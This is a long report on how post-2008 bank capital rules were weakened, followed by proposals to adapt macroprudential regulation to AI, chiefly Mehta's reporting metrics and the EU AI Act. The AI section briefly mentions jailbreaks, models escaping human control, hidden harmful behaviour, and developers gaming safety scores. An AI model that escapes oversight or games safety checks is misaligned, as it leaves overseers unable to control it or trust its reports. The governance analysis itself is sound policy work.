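A bank can keep a loan and pass on the risk. In a credit default swap, the bank pays a regular fee to a seller, who compensates it if the borrower defaults. If the swap meets the regulator's conditions, the bank can replace the borrower's risk weight with the seller's, which may be much lower.

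*Banks and capital requirements* (Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, 2026) combined European records of these swaps with data on large corporate loans from November 2017 to April 2024. It compared loans by the same bank to firms in countries with different buffer rates. When a country raised its buffer by one percentage point, the uninsured share of a loan to a firm there fell by about 53 percentage points. For a £100 loan with a risk weight of 100%, that is about £53 more protection in response to a requirement for at most £1 of extra capital.

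Few banks and borrowers can use this method. The sample covers 388 banks and 1,015 firms, but only 61 of the banks used credit default swaps, and nobody trades swaps on most smaller companies. A bank that buys a swap may be safer because the seller will bear the loss if the borrower defaults. Whether the whole system is safer depends on whether the sellers can pay, which AIG could not do in 2008.

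### Private credit and the banks behind it

Nonbanks held $256.8 trillion of assets at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board (2025). Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, while banks' assets grew by 4.7%. This is weak evidence that risk moved out of banks, because the total includes pension funds and insurers, rising asset prices accounted for some of the growth, and the nonbank share was about the same before the pandemic. Nonbanks whose lending could create bank-like risks held only $76.3 trillion, but their assets grew by 12%.

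The American dispute is mainly about private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar firms make directly to companies. Bowman (2026), in *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, puts the American market at about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 10% of corporate borrowing. Banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, which she blames on capital requirements that are too high for the risk involved. She also objects that a bank needs less capital to lend to a private credit fund than to lend directly to a sound company.

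Suppose a company needs £100. The bank can lend it the money itself, or lend £60 to a fund whose investors provide the other £40. If the risk weight is 100% for the company and 20% for the fund, and the bank must have capital of 10%, the two routes compare as follows:

| | Direct loan | Loan through a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | £100 | £60 |
| Fund's investors provide | £0 | £40 |
| Bank capital required | £10 | £1.20 |
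| Total available to absorb losses | £10 | £41.20 |

The rules do favour the fund, as Bowman says, but the weight is lower because the fund's investors lose their money first. More money can therefore absorb the losses on a bad loan before they reach the bank's depositors.

Bowman supports a proposal to cut the risk weight on loans to financially strong companies from 100% to 65%, which would reduce the capital for the direct loan to £6.50. The cut would probably bring only part of the lending back to banks. She says one type of private credit fund makes most of its loans at four percentage points or more above a benchmark interest rate, while large banks mostly charge two points or less. Many of the funds' borrowers are therefore riskier companies, which the lower weight would not cover. Bowman also thinks some of these loans belong outside banks.

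Barr, by contrast, argues that as nonbanks grow, banks need strong capital and liquidity to withstand shocks from them, and that regulators should restrict unsafe practices at nonbanks instead of relaxing the rules for banks. American banks had committed more than $2.6 trillion in loans and credit lines to other financial firms by the second half of 2025. In a panic, those firms may draw on their credit lines just when banks are losing money elsewhere. They may also start a loss spiral by selling assets that banks own too. Lower requirements for banks could also lead nonbanks to take more risk to compete.

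The British evidence gives Barr some support, because tighter requirements still reduced lending after allowing for the measured leakage. His case for strong banks holds whatever caused private credit to grow. Bowman's case is stronger where a capital rule clearly overstates the risk of a loan, since banks then lose safe business needlessly. She also points out that most bank loans to these funds have good collateral, so defaults would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks. But collateral does not remove the risk that many funds will need cash at once, and some have already faced a wave of withdrawals by their investors.

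Barr's alternative requires regulating nonbanks, but FSOC has not designated a nonbank since 2014. Regulators also lack the data to judge the risk. The Financial Stability Board found severe gaps in the data on private credit, and American banks list loans to hedge funds, private credit funds and several other kinds of firm under a single reporting code. The Federal Reserve plans to make the largest banks report the assets, income and leverage of the nonbanks they lend to.

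## How the post-2008 rules were weakened

Lawmakers have repealed very little of what they passed after 2008. They and the regulators have weakened the rules in ways that leave most of the legal text standing:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Raise a threshold | In May 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest bank rules apply automatically from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion |
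| Recalibrate | In November 2025 American regulators cut the leverage ratio required of the largest banks |
| Delay | In June 2025 the European Commission postponed new trading rules for the second time |
| Narrow supervision | In August 2026 two American regulators limited what examiners may formally criticise |
| Cut staff and data | The Office of Financial Research planned to shrink from the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in 2025 to 72 in 2026 |
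| Leave a power unused | FSOC has designated no nonbank under section 113 since December 2014 |

Only the first of these needed a vote in a legislature.

### The 2018 law

The Dodd-Frank Act applied its stricter rules to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. That put regional banks in the same legal class as JPMorgan Chase, which was about 50 times the size of the smallest of them. Even Barney Frank, one of the two politicians the act is named after, came to think the threshold was too low.

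The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision to $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159, with support from 16 Democrats in the Senate and 33 in the House. Several of the Democratic senators faced re-election that year in states that Donald Trump had won. The bill also exempted small banks from some mortgage rules and from the ban on trading for their own profit, so its supporters could present it as help for local lenders. Regional banks gained more than small banks did, and Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The largest banks got little, which made the bill easier for Democrats to support.

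If the threshold had grown with the American economy since 2010, it would have been less than $70 billion by 2018, so economic growth does not explain the size of the change.

The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, so their lighter treatment was partly the regulator's choice. At the meeting where the Board approved the tailoring rule, Jerome Powell, then chair, said the Board was using discretion that the law had given it (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2019). Lael Brainard had cast the only vote against the draft (RegReport, *Fed Board to consider final rules on prudential standards, resolution plan requirements*, 2019).

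Regulators are now raising more thresholds. In September 2026 they raised the size limit for a bank to qualify for an examination every 18 months from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. The Federal Reserve is also designing a rule to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. EconoTimes reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, says some have not changed in four decades.

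### The fight over the final Basel III rules

The Basel Committee completed Basel III in December 2017, and American regulators announced their support the same day (Federal Reserve, *U.S. banking agencies support conclusion of reforms to international capital standards*, 2017). They did not propose rules to carry it out until July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Bowman and another governor, Christopher Waller, voted against the proposal.

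Banks ran television advertisements against the proposal, some during American football games, and prepared to sue. Housing and civil rights groups also objected to higher risk weights on mortgages with small deposits, which many first-time and minority buyers need. In March 2024 Powell told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that September, but regulators never formally issued it. He gave up the post in February 2025, before the new president could try to remove him, and Bowman succeeded him.

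Regulators published a replacement in March 2026:

| Plan | Estimated change in required CET1 |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 16% higher for the affected banks |
| September 2024 | 9% higher for G-SIBs |
| March 2026 | 4.8% lower for the largest banks |

The three estimates cover slightly different groups of banks, and the last includes changes to the stress tests. These differences are far too small to explain the reversal.

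The 2026 package has three parts: the Basel III rules for the largest banks, a new calculation of the G-SIB surcharge, and lower risk weights for most other banks. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the first two soon. According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), the Board is due to vote on all three on 10 December. The final versions may differ from the proposals.

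Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counted more than 20 important points on which the March proposal was weaker than the international standard. One concerns the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank trades. A bank can calculate the capital this needs with its own models or with a standard formula. Under Basel III, models cannot push a bank's total requirement below a floor, set at 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas. The proposal has no such floor, and makes the standard formula a ceiling for trading risk. For a bank that only trades, and for which the formula gives £10 billion:

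| The bank's own model gives | Basel III requires | The American proposal requires |
|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | £7.25 billion | £5 billion |
| £13 billion | £13 billion | £10 billion |

The package would also tighten one rule by requiring large regional banks to count losses on bonds available for sale, though still not on bonds held to maturity.

### The leverage ratio and the surcharge

From 2018 the eight American G-SIBs needed a leverage ratio of at least 5%. In November 2025 regulators adopted a rule that replaces this with 3% plus half of the bank's surcharge under the Basel method. A bank with a 2% surcharge now needs 4%, so its capital requirement on $1 trillion of exposures falls from $50 billion to $40 billion. The new formula is the one in the Basel standard, so regulators kept the international minimum and removed what the American rule had added to it.

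The average requirement for the eight banks is now 3.9%, according to *Courting Crisis* (Kress 2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Jeremy Kress and two economists. They expect lower surcharges, which are part of the formula, to reduce it further, to 3.7% by the end of 2027.

The second American surcharge score has a defect. It uses fixed multipliers, so a bank's score rises even when the bank grows only as fast as the economy. If a bank scores 400 and both it and the economy grow by 5% a year, after ten years it scores about 650 and its surcharge has risen from 2% to 3.5%. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Waller argued that this had made requirements too strict. The proposal would index the score to GDP from now on and make a one-time cut to offset part of the past growth.

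The proposal would also cut short-term funding's share of the banks' total scores from about 30% to the 20% the Federal Reserve had intended. Barr argues, however, that if banks rely on this funding more than regulators expected, the danger is also greater than regulators thought. He reports that such funding grew from about 30% of the banks' risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024. In total, the surcharge changes would cut the required CET1 of the largest banks by 3.8%, or $33 billion.

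Banks disagree about which changes they want. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported measuring short-term funding without dividing it by risk-weighted assets, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns. That division favours banks with large loan books, so the change would shift part of the surcharge onto them.

### Limits on supervisors

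According to Sanneh (*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026), the OCC and the FDIC told examiners on 27 August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look at past conduct. The safety and soundness rule also sets a higher threshold for formal criticism and leaves banks more responsible for managing smaller risks (Sanneh, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, 2026).

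Its supporters say that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and miss the main danger. Silicon Valley Bank gives them some support, since it failed despite 31 open findings. But examiners give many warnings before any financial damage occurs. FDIC examiners had been criticising how Signature Bank managed liquidity, yet the bank was profitable shortly before it failed. A stricter test of what counts as material gives a bank more room to dispute such criticism.

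The Federal Reserve has also loosened its supervision of banks. According to a June 2026 speech by Barr, the largest banks had about half as many formal instructions to fix problems at the end of 2025 as in 2024. The share of large banks rated well managed doubled after the Board loosened the rating system. Barr calls this "grade inflation". Better management might explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Barr also reports that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. The OCC, which depends on fees from banks to fund its examiners, will charge 25% less in 2027.

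Some of the reorganisation could improve supervision, if the remaining staff can cover the work. Consultants who reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the division of power between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks had weakened supervision. Bowman is now creating five supervisory regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). That structure could have shortened the seven months that supervisors spent drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

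### Britain and the European Union

In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for the tier 1 capital that British banks need as a group, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Tier 1 capital is slightly broader than CET1. The FPC argued that some large banks had become less systemically important and that regulators now measured risk better. The benchmark only guides requirements, so no bank's requirement fell that day.

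The European Commission postponed the EU's new trading-book rules from January 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, each time because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks might lose business. Britain delayed most of its final Basel III rules until 2027 for a similar reason, and delayed the part on banks' own trading models until 2028.

### The case for easing the rules

Supporters of the American changes point out that regulators added risk weights, surcharges, stress tests and leverage limits at different times, and that some of these cover the same loss. For example, a stress test projects trading losses and the cost of fraud and lawsuits. The 2023 proposal would have raised the ordinary capital charges for both without removing them from the test. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Bowman said that regulators had reviewed such overlaps so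 that the combined requirement would not be "overly punitive".

Supporters of the changes also think the rules have pushed useful business away from banks. House Republicans urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily or harm growth (House Financial Services Committee, *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules*, 2025). Wiener expects the new rules to bring banks back into the mortgage market, which they had pulled away from (*New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, 2026). Supporters similarly argue that the leverage ratio discourages banks from dealing in Treasuries, and Bowman wants the ratio to be a backstop to the risk-based rules again.

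The evidence behind some of the numbers is thin. Regulators began collecting detailed data on the 2023 proposal's effects three months after publishing it. According to Banking Dive, the FDIC's chairman doubts that a complex standard formula can accurately measure operational risk (the risk of loss from fraud, errors and lawsuits).

In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), Powell supported seeking comment on all three proposals. He said regulators should re-examine their rules regularly and that the Basel proposal would preserve the overall level of the core requirements for the largest banks.

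The arguments about overlap and indexing are the strongest, but neither requires lower total capital, since regulators could have removed the double counting and kept the overall level the same. The benefit to lending is also likely to be small. Kress and his co-authors report that the package would lower the banking system's CET1 ratio from 13.4% to about 12.9%. If the findings in the surveys by Malovaná and her colleagues also apply to reductions in capital, a cut of half a percentage point would raise annual credit growth by less than 0.4 percentage points.

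### The case against

Barr has voted against each of the recent cuts in capital requirements for large banks. He objects mainly to their combined effect. Together with the leverage and stress-test changes, the March proposals would lower the tier 1 capital required of G-SIBs by 6%, or $60 billion. Regulators had justified the lower leverage ratio by pointing to strong risk-based rules, and four months later they proposed to weaken those rules too.

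The regulators' estimates also assume that banks would not react. Kress and his co-authors expect banks to pay out some of the freed capital and to buy assets with low risk weights, until the leverage ratio limits them again. They note that the largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026 and attribute this directly to deregulation, although high profits could explain part of it.

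They reject the claim that capital rules drive lending to nonbanks. Banks' share of credit to households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, as their capital requirements increased. Bowman's figures show banks losing ground in corporate lending after 2015. Both can be true because the two measures cover different loans and years. Neither isolates the effect of the rules. In 2011 banks were recovering from a crisis, which would have raised their share anyway.

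In his June speech, Barr compares deregulation to buying less insurance. His evidence includes a study by the economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Emil Verner, who found that American states that deregulated less in the 1980s had smaller credit booms and milder recessions afterwards. The study is useful because it compares states within one country, but the deregulation it examines relaxed limits on where banks could operate, not capital requirements.

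### Why rules erode

Barr thinks that as a crisis recedes into the past, people underestimate the chance of another and forget how much harm one does. The timing fits his view, since Congress raised the threshold ten years after Lehman Brothers failed. The bank failures of 2023 revived support for stricter rules only briefly, perhaps because the rescue of depositors kept the damage small.

The benefits of capital rules are also spread thinly across the population. Suppose a rule reduces the chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points a year, and a crisis would cost 20% of a $30 trillion economy. The expected benefit is $6 billion a year, or about $18 for each American, and nobody would notice receiving it. Eight banks, by contrast, share the $60 billion reduction in required capital, an average of $7.5 billion each, and they can afford to employ people to read every proposal.

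Countries also compete, and the delays in Europe show how this can postpone a rule without anyone proposing a weaker one. Each authority can say it supports the rule and is only waiting for the others.

Some of these changes corrected badly designed rules, after regulators had learned from using them. Fixed-dollar thresholds and scores also become stricter as the economy grows, so part of the easing restores the original strictness. But such a correction should stop at the original level, and the 2018 threshold went far beyond it. Regulators have also been slower to correct rules that proved too weak, such as the treatment of bonds held to maturity.

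### Which rules lasted

| Rule | Legal basis | Automatic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel minimum capital ratios | International standard and national rules | Yes | Intact |
| Annual G-SIB list | International standard | Yes | Intact since 2011 |
| Central clearing of standard interest rate swaps | Statute | Yes | Intact |
| $50 billion threshold | Statute | Yes | Raised in 2018 |
| American leverage requirement above Basel's | Agency rule | Yes | Removed in 2025 |
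| American surcharge above Basel's | Agency rule | Yes | Intact since 2015, but reduction proposed |
| Designation of nonbanks | Statute | No | Unused since 2014 |
| Examiners' criticism of banks | Mostly agency practice | No | Limited in 2026 |

Putting a rule in a statute does not seem to protect it much. The $50 billion threshold, set by statute, lasted eight years, not as long as the American leverage requirement that an agency added in 2014. FSOC's power is still in the law, but nobody uses it.

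The G-SIB list operates automatically, which protects it from the neglect that designation has suffered. But regulators can still change a formula, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the stress capital buffers that its stress test would normally have updated.

Industry support explains part of the rest. Clearing houses are well organised and defend mandatory clearing because they earn money from it. But the Basel minimum ratios survived even though banks opposed them in 2010, most likely because a country that goes below an agreed minimum must explain itself to other governments, and its banks may be distrusted abroad. American regulators could cut the leverage requirement to the Basel level without facing these problems.

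This is only the most plausible interpretation, because there are so few cases, and the vote due on 10 December will test it. If the Board keeps the departures Barr listed, the United States will have not only removed its own additions to the international standard but also gone below it.

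## Proposals to apply bank regulation's tools to AI

Some AI researchers describe a danger much like the one Crockett saw in banking, where participants each act sensibly but together cause harm. Their account of this danger is fairly developed, but there are few rules to address it. At least one researcher has adapted the Basel rules to AI, and European lawmakers have borrowed the term "systemic risk" for powerful AI models.

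### Structural AI risk

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, rather than from one system's fault or misuse. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a fault, and a criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is misusing it. Structural harm may occur even when every system does what its owner wants.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI system plots against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers, which gives households money to spend and firms a reason to please them. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments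 will need people less, and people will have less influence over them.

If one firm replaces half its staff with AI, its costs fall and its sales hardly change, because its former employees were a tiny share of its customers. If every firm does the same, households lose much of the income that gave firms a reason to serve them. But a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to its competitors. This is the same fallacy of composition as when every bank sells loans to restore its own capital ratio.

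Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying. A government could tax those companies and support the people who lost their jobs, but it would then depend less on its citizens, who would depend more on it. Others dispute the diagnosis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, questions the mechanisms in this account and a similar one.

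The remedies are much less developed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try hardest to get around the most costly ones, and countries without limits may grow richer. Bank regulators call the first difficulty the boundary problem, and the second resembles the competition between countries that delayed Europe's trading-book rules.

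The paper states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. BIS economists were in a similar position before 2008, but they had long records of credit and past crises to study.

### Mehta's reporting system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference in July, is the most detailed attempt to adapt the Basel rules to AI. It addresses risks that build up at several leading AI developers at once, a narrower danger than gradual disempowerment. For example, a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) may work on similar models at other companies before any of them has finished its own review.

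Mehta would start with the models that developers use internally. These are often the most capable, and most existing rules apply only when a company releases a model.

Under his plan, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report four kinds of problem to a government coordinator:

- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks
- signs that a model is escaping human control
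- security breaches, such as theft of a model
- failures of alignment, such as hidden harmful behaviour

The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts who already have a plan, such as cutting a model off from the network. It would also look for links between reports, such as the same jailbreak working at two companies.

For the United States, Mehta suggests splitting the coordinator's job between two parts of the Commerce Department: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither can require such reports today, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

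The plan has a counterpart for each of six parts of bank regulation:

| Bank regulation | Mehta's version for AI | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital requirements | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | None |
| G-SIB list | Designation of "systemically important" AI developers | EU AI Act's class of systemic-risk models |
| Countercyclical buffer | Stricter requirements when capabilities advance quickly | None |
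| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing power, test results and incidents | Partly covered by the EU AI Act and voluntary reports |
| Resolution plans | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | Some companies' earlier promises to pause |
| Supervisors' technical expertise | A government unit that can check developers' claims | AI institutes in the UK, US and EU |

### The three metrics

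Mehta's equivalent of risk-weighted assets is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's wishes:

*ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach*

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A completely isolated model would score almost zero, so highly capable models would have a small minimum reach score.

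Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

*CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)*

An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access to the model.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers give it hostile prompts or long, unfamiliar tasks.

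Mehta applies all three to an imaginary "Model X", a research agent that about 400 of a developer's own staff use. It also writes code into a system that feeds the company's products, which increases its reach:

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ECAR | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The rules would use the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in the strictest tier (5 × 10²⁵ and above). Mehta attributes this to the developer's failure to disclose fully which tools the model can use, and he wants secrecy to lead to stricter rules in this way. In his example, though, the uncertainty about reach matters more. Even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is still above the threshold.

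The testing record looks like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X is 412 short of the 1,000 weighted hours that the strictest tier requires, and its ARS of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the model further, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools before outside testers had evaluated it.

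The weights give independent testing more credit, but the developer could still reach 1,000 with about 1,370 more hours from its own team. To reduce this problem, Mehta would discount hours that testers spend on weaknesses others have already examined.

### Designation and the Capability Surge Index

Mehta also proposes designating Systemically Important AI Institutions, companies whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the industry. The criteria are the capabilities of a company's models, its share of computing power and how many other products depend on it. Mehta gives no score or cut-off, so the regulator would have to judge case by case, as FSOC does with nonbanks.

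The Capability Surge Index would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast the designated companies' combined ECAR has risen over weeks or a few quarters, along with results on standard tests of AI agents and any dangerous capabilities that models have newly reached. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how far to tighten the rules. This is the Basel Committee's guided discretion, though Mehta gives no formula for turning the index into a requirement.

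The index shares a weakness with the G-SIB score. Because ECAR measures autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous model, it would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous. The part of the index based on ECAR would therefore miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy, which is one of the most important changes to detect. The test results could reveal such a surge, as could an absolute scale like the Federal Reserve's fixed multipliers for banks.

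### Gaming and capture

Developers could meet the targets without making their models safer, which Mehta considers the most important way his system could fail. Drawing on Basel III, he proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, to limit how low a company's own estimate could go. Companies would publish both figures, and outside auditors could check them. Averaging over time would also reduce the benefit of looking safe on a single day, as banks do at the end of the year.

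Mehta would try to limit the industry's influence over regulators by making officials wait before taking jobs at AI companies and disclose private meetings with them. He also worries that a government could use the reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. He would restrict what the coordinator collects, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the law expire unless legislators renewed it.

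The expiry date would protect companies from an abusive regulator, but it would also make the rules easier to remove. Opponents would only have to block a renewal, whereas opponents of a bank rule after 2008 usually had to persuade someone to change it.

Nobody has tested the design, and its thresholds are illustrations that a pilot would have to calibrate. Mehta proposes exercises with simulated incidents, such as an insider stealing a model, to compare response times with and without the system. Even a successful pilot would reveal little about gradual disempowerment, since the metrics cover the safety of models and not how much influence people retain. Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several places.

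### The EU's systemic-risk models

The European Union's AI Act already defines a class of "systemic risk" models. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, which gives the law a way to fix an outdated fixed threshold, a problem American bank regulators struggled with.

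Companies with such models have four main duties under *Article 55*: to test the models, including with hostile prompts; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the models from cyberattacks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

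Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the law ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced individual models, while financial regulators look at how firms interact. In banking terms, the law's duties are closer to microprudential than macroprudential regulation.

Suppose most large employers screen job applicants with the same model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half the threshold. One flaw in it could shut the same people out of jobs across the economy. The Commission could try to designate the model for its impact, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the legal definition covers only risks that are markedly greater in the most advanced models. By the same logic, an older model could leave the class when better ones appear, even if people still use it just as widely.

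Model X shows a different gap in the law. Its training took 30 times the threshold, but the law would largely not cover a model that is never released outside the company, according to Mehta.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

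### Technology suppliers to finance

EU financial regulators can also oversee technology companies directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, they designate suppliers as critical according to how many financial firms depend on them, how important those firms are and how easily the firms could switch suppliers. The last criterion, substitutability, is also part of the G-SIB score.

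In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect them and recommend changes. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using a supplier that leaves a serious risk unresolved.

Britain has a similar law, under which the Treasury chooses the suppliers and financial regulators set rules for them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not chosen any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. Both laws cover only services to the financial sector, so neither addresses how much hospitals or power companies depend on the same supplier.

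Whether AI endangers the financial system itself is a separate question. In October 2025 the IMF warned that share prices could fall sharply if AI profits disappointed investors. That December, the ESRB's scientific advisers warned that financial firms might depend on a few suppliers, or use such similar models that they all trade the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test in which many firms' models receive the same misleading signal, and would require firms whose models are too alike to hold extra capital. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts more weight on preventive limits, which it argues monitoring cannot replace when the damage would be irreversible. These ideas concern ordinary financial regulation, so they don't depend on AI companies resembling banks.

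### A stability board for technology

In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed "technoprudential" regulation, a name they modelled on "macroprudential". They wanted an international Geotechnology Stability Board, similar to the Financial Stability Board, to spot dangers from AI early and coordinate the response. It would work with national regulators and directly with large technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compared to systemically important banks.

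They also proposed a scientific body to establish the facts about AI, and arms-control-style agreements between the United States and China. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but governments do not appear to have created a stability board.

Bremmer and Suleyman said much less than Mehta about what the board would measure or require. The financial board has no binding powers either, but its members can carry out what they agree on because they already supervise banks at home. Most countries have no equivalent supervisor for AI companies, so a technology board would have fewer ways to carry out its recommendations.

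### What could carry over

A rule for AI could serve the same purpose as a bank rule without taking the same form. The credit-to-GDP gap is an imperfect measure, and regulators often depart from it, but it gives them a common figure against which to explain their decisions in public. A government worried about gradual disempowerment could use labour's share of national income in the same way. For example, the law could require a named authority to make a decision whenever the share fell by three percentage points in five years, such as from 60% to 57%. The fall might have causes other than AI, but the authority would have to say whether it thought so and what it would do.

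That authority would also need a duty to act. Gradual disempowerment would affect jobs, taxes, culture and elections, so each ministry could leave the problem to another, as White feared financial agencies would. A legal power can also go unused for years, as one of FSOC's did. Mehta's plan partly addresses this problem by deciding in advance who handles each kind of report.

Regulators can begin collecting data before anyone agrees on limits. The G-SIB score depends on comparable figures from large banks, and Mehta accepts that nobody yet has such figures on the links between AI companies. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that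 the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Reciprocity may be the hardest function of bank regulation to reproduce for AI. Foreign banks have to match a country's countercyclical buffer rate, but an AI company that slows down cannot make its rivals slow down too.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though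 they thought this was slightly too low. Competition and Anthropic's other research, which continues during the delay, both help explain why the figure is so small.

A common rule could have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. One option is to make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for this work. Lifland reports that such a wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

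The EU can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell models there. But a company can use a model for its own research without selling it anywhere, so the governments of the countries where developers work would have to agree on a limit. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would mean slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Amodei also wants them to coordinate on safety, but he rejects a complete pause as unworkable and undesirable.

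## Where the comparison between finance and AI fails

Bank supervisors can usually check a bank's accounts, count on shareholders' money to cover its losses, and expect a central bank to lend to it in a panic. Mehta, whose proposed metrics for AI imitate the Basel rules, lists four ways AI is different. Nobody can audit AI capability like a balance sheet, no market constantly reprices the danger from an AI developer, capabilities change within weeks or months, and there is no lender of last resort. AI also differs from finance in how much past evidence exists, what kind of harm regulators fear, and whether society could recover from it.

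### Measurement

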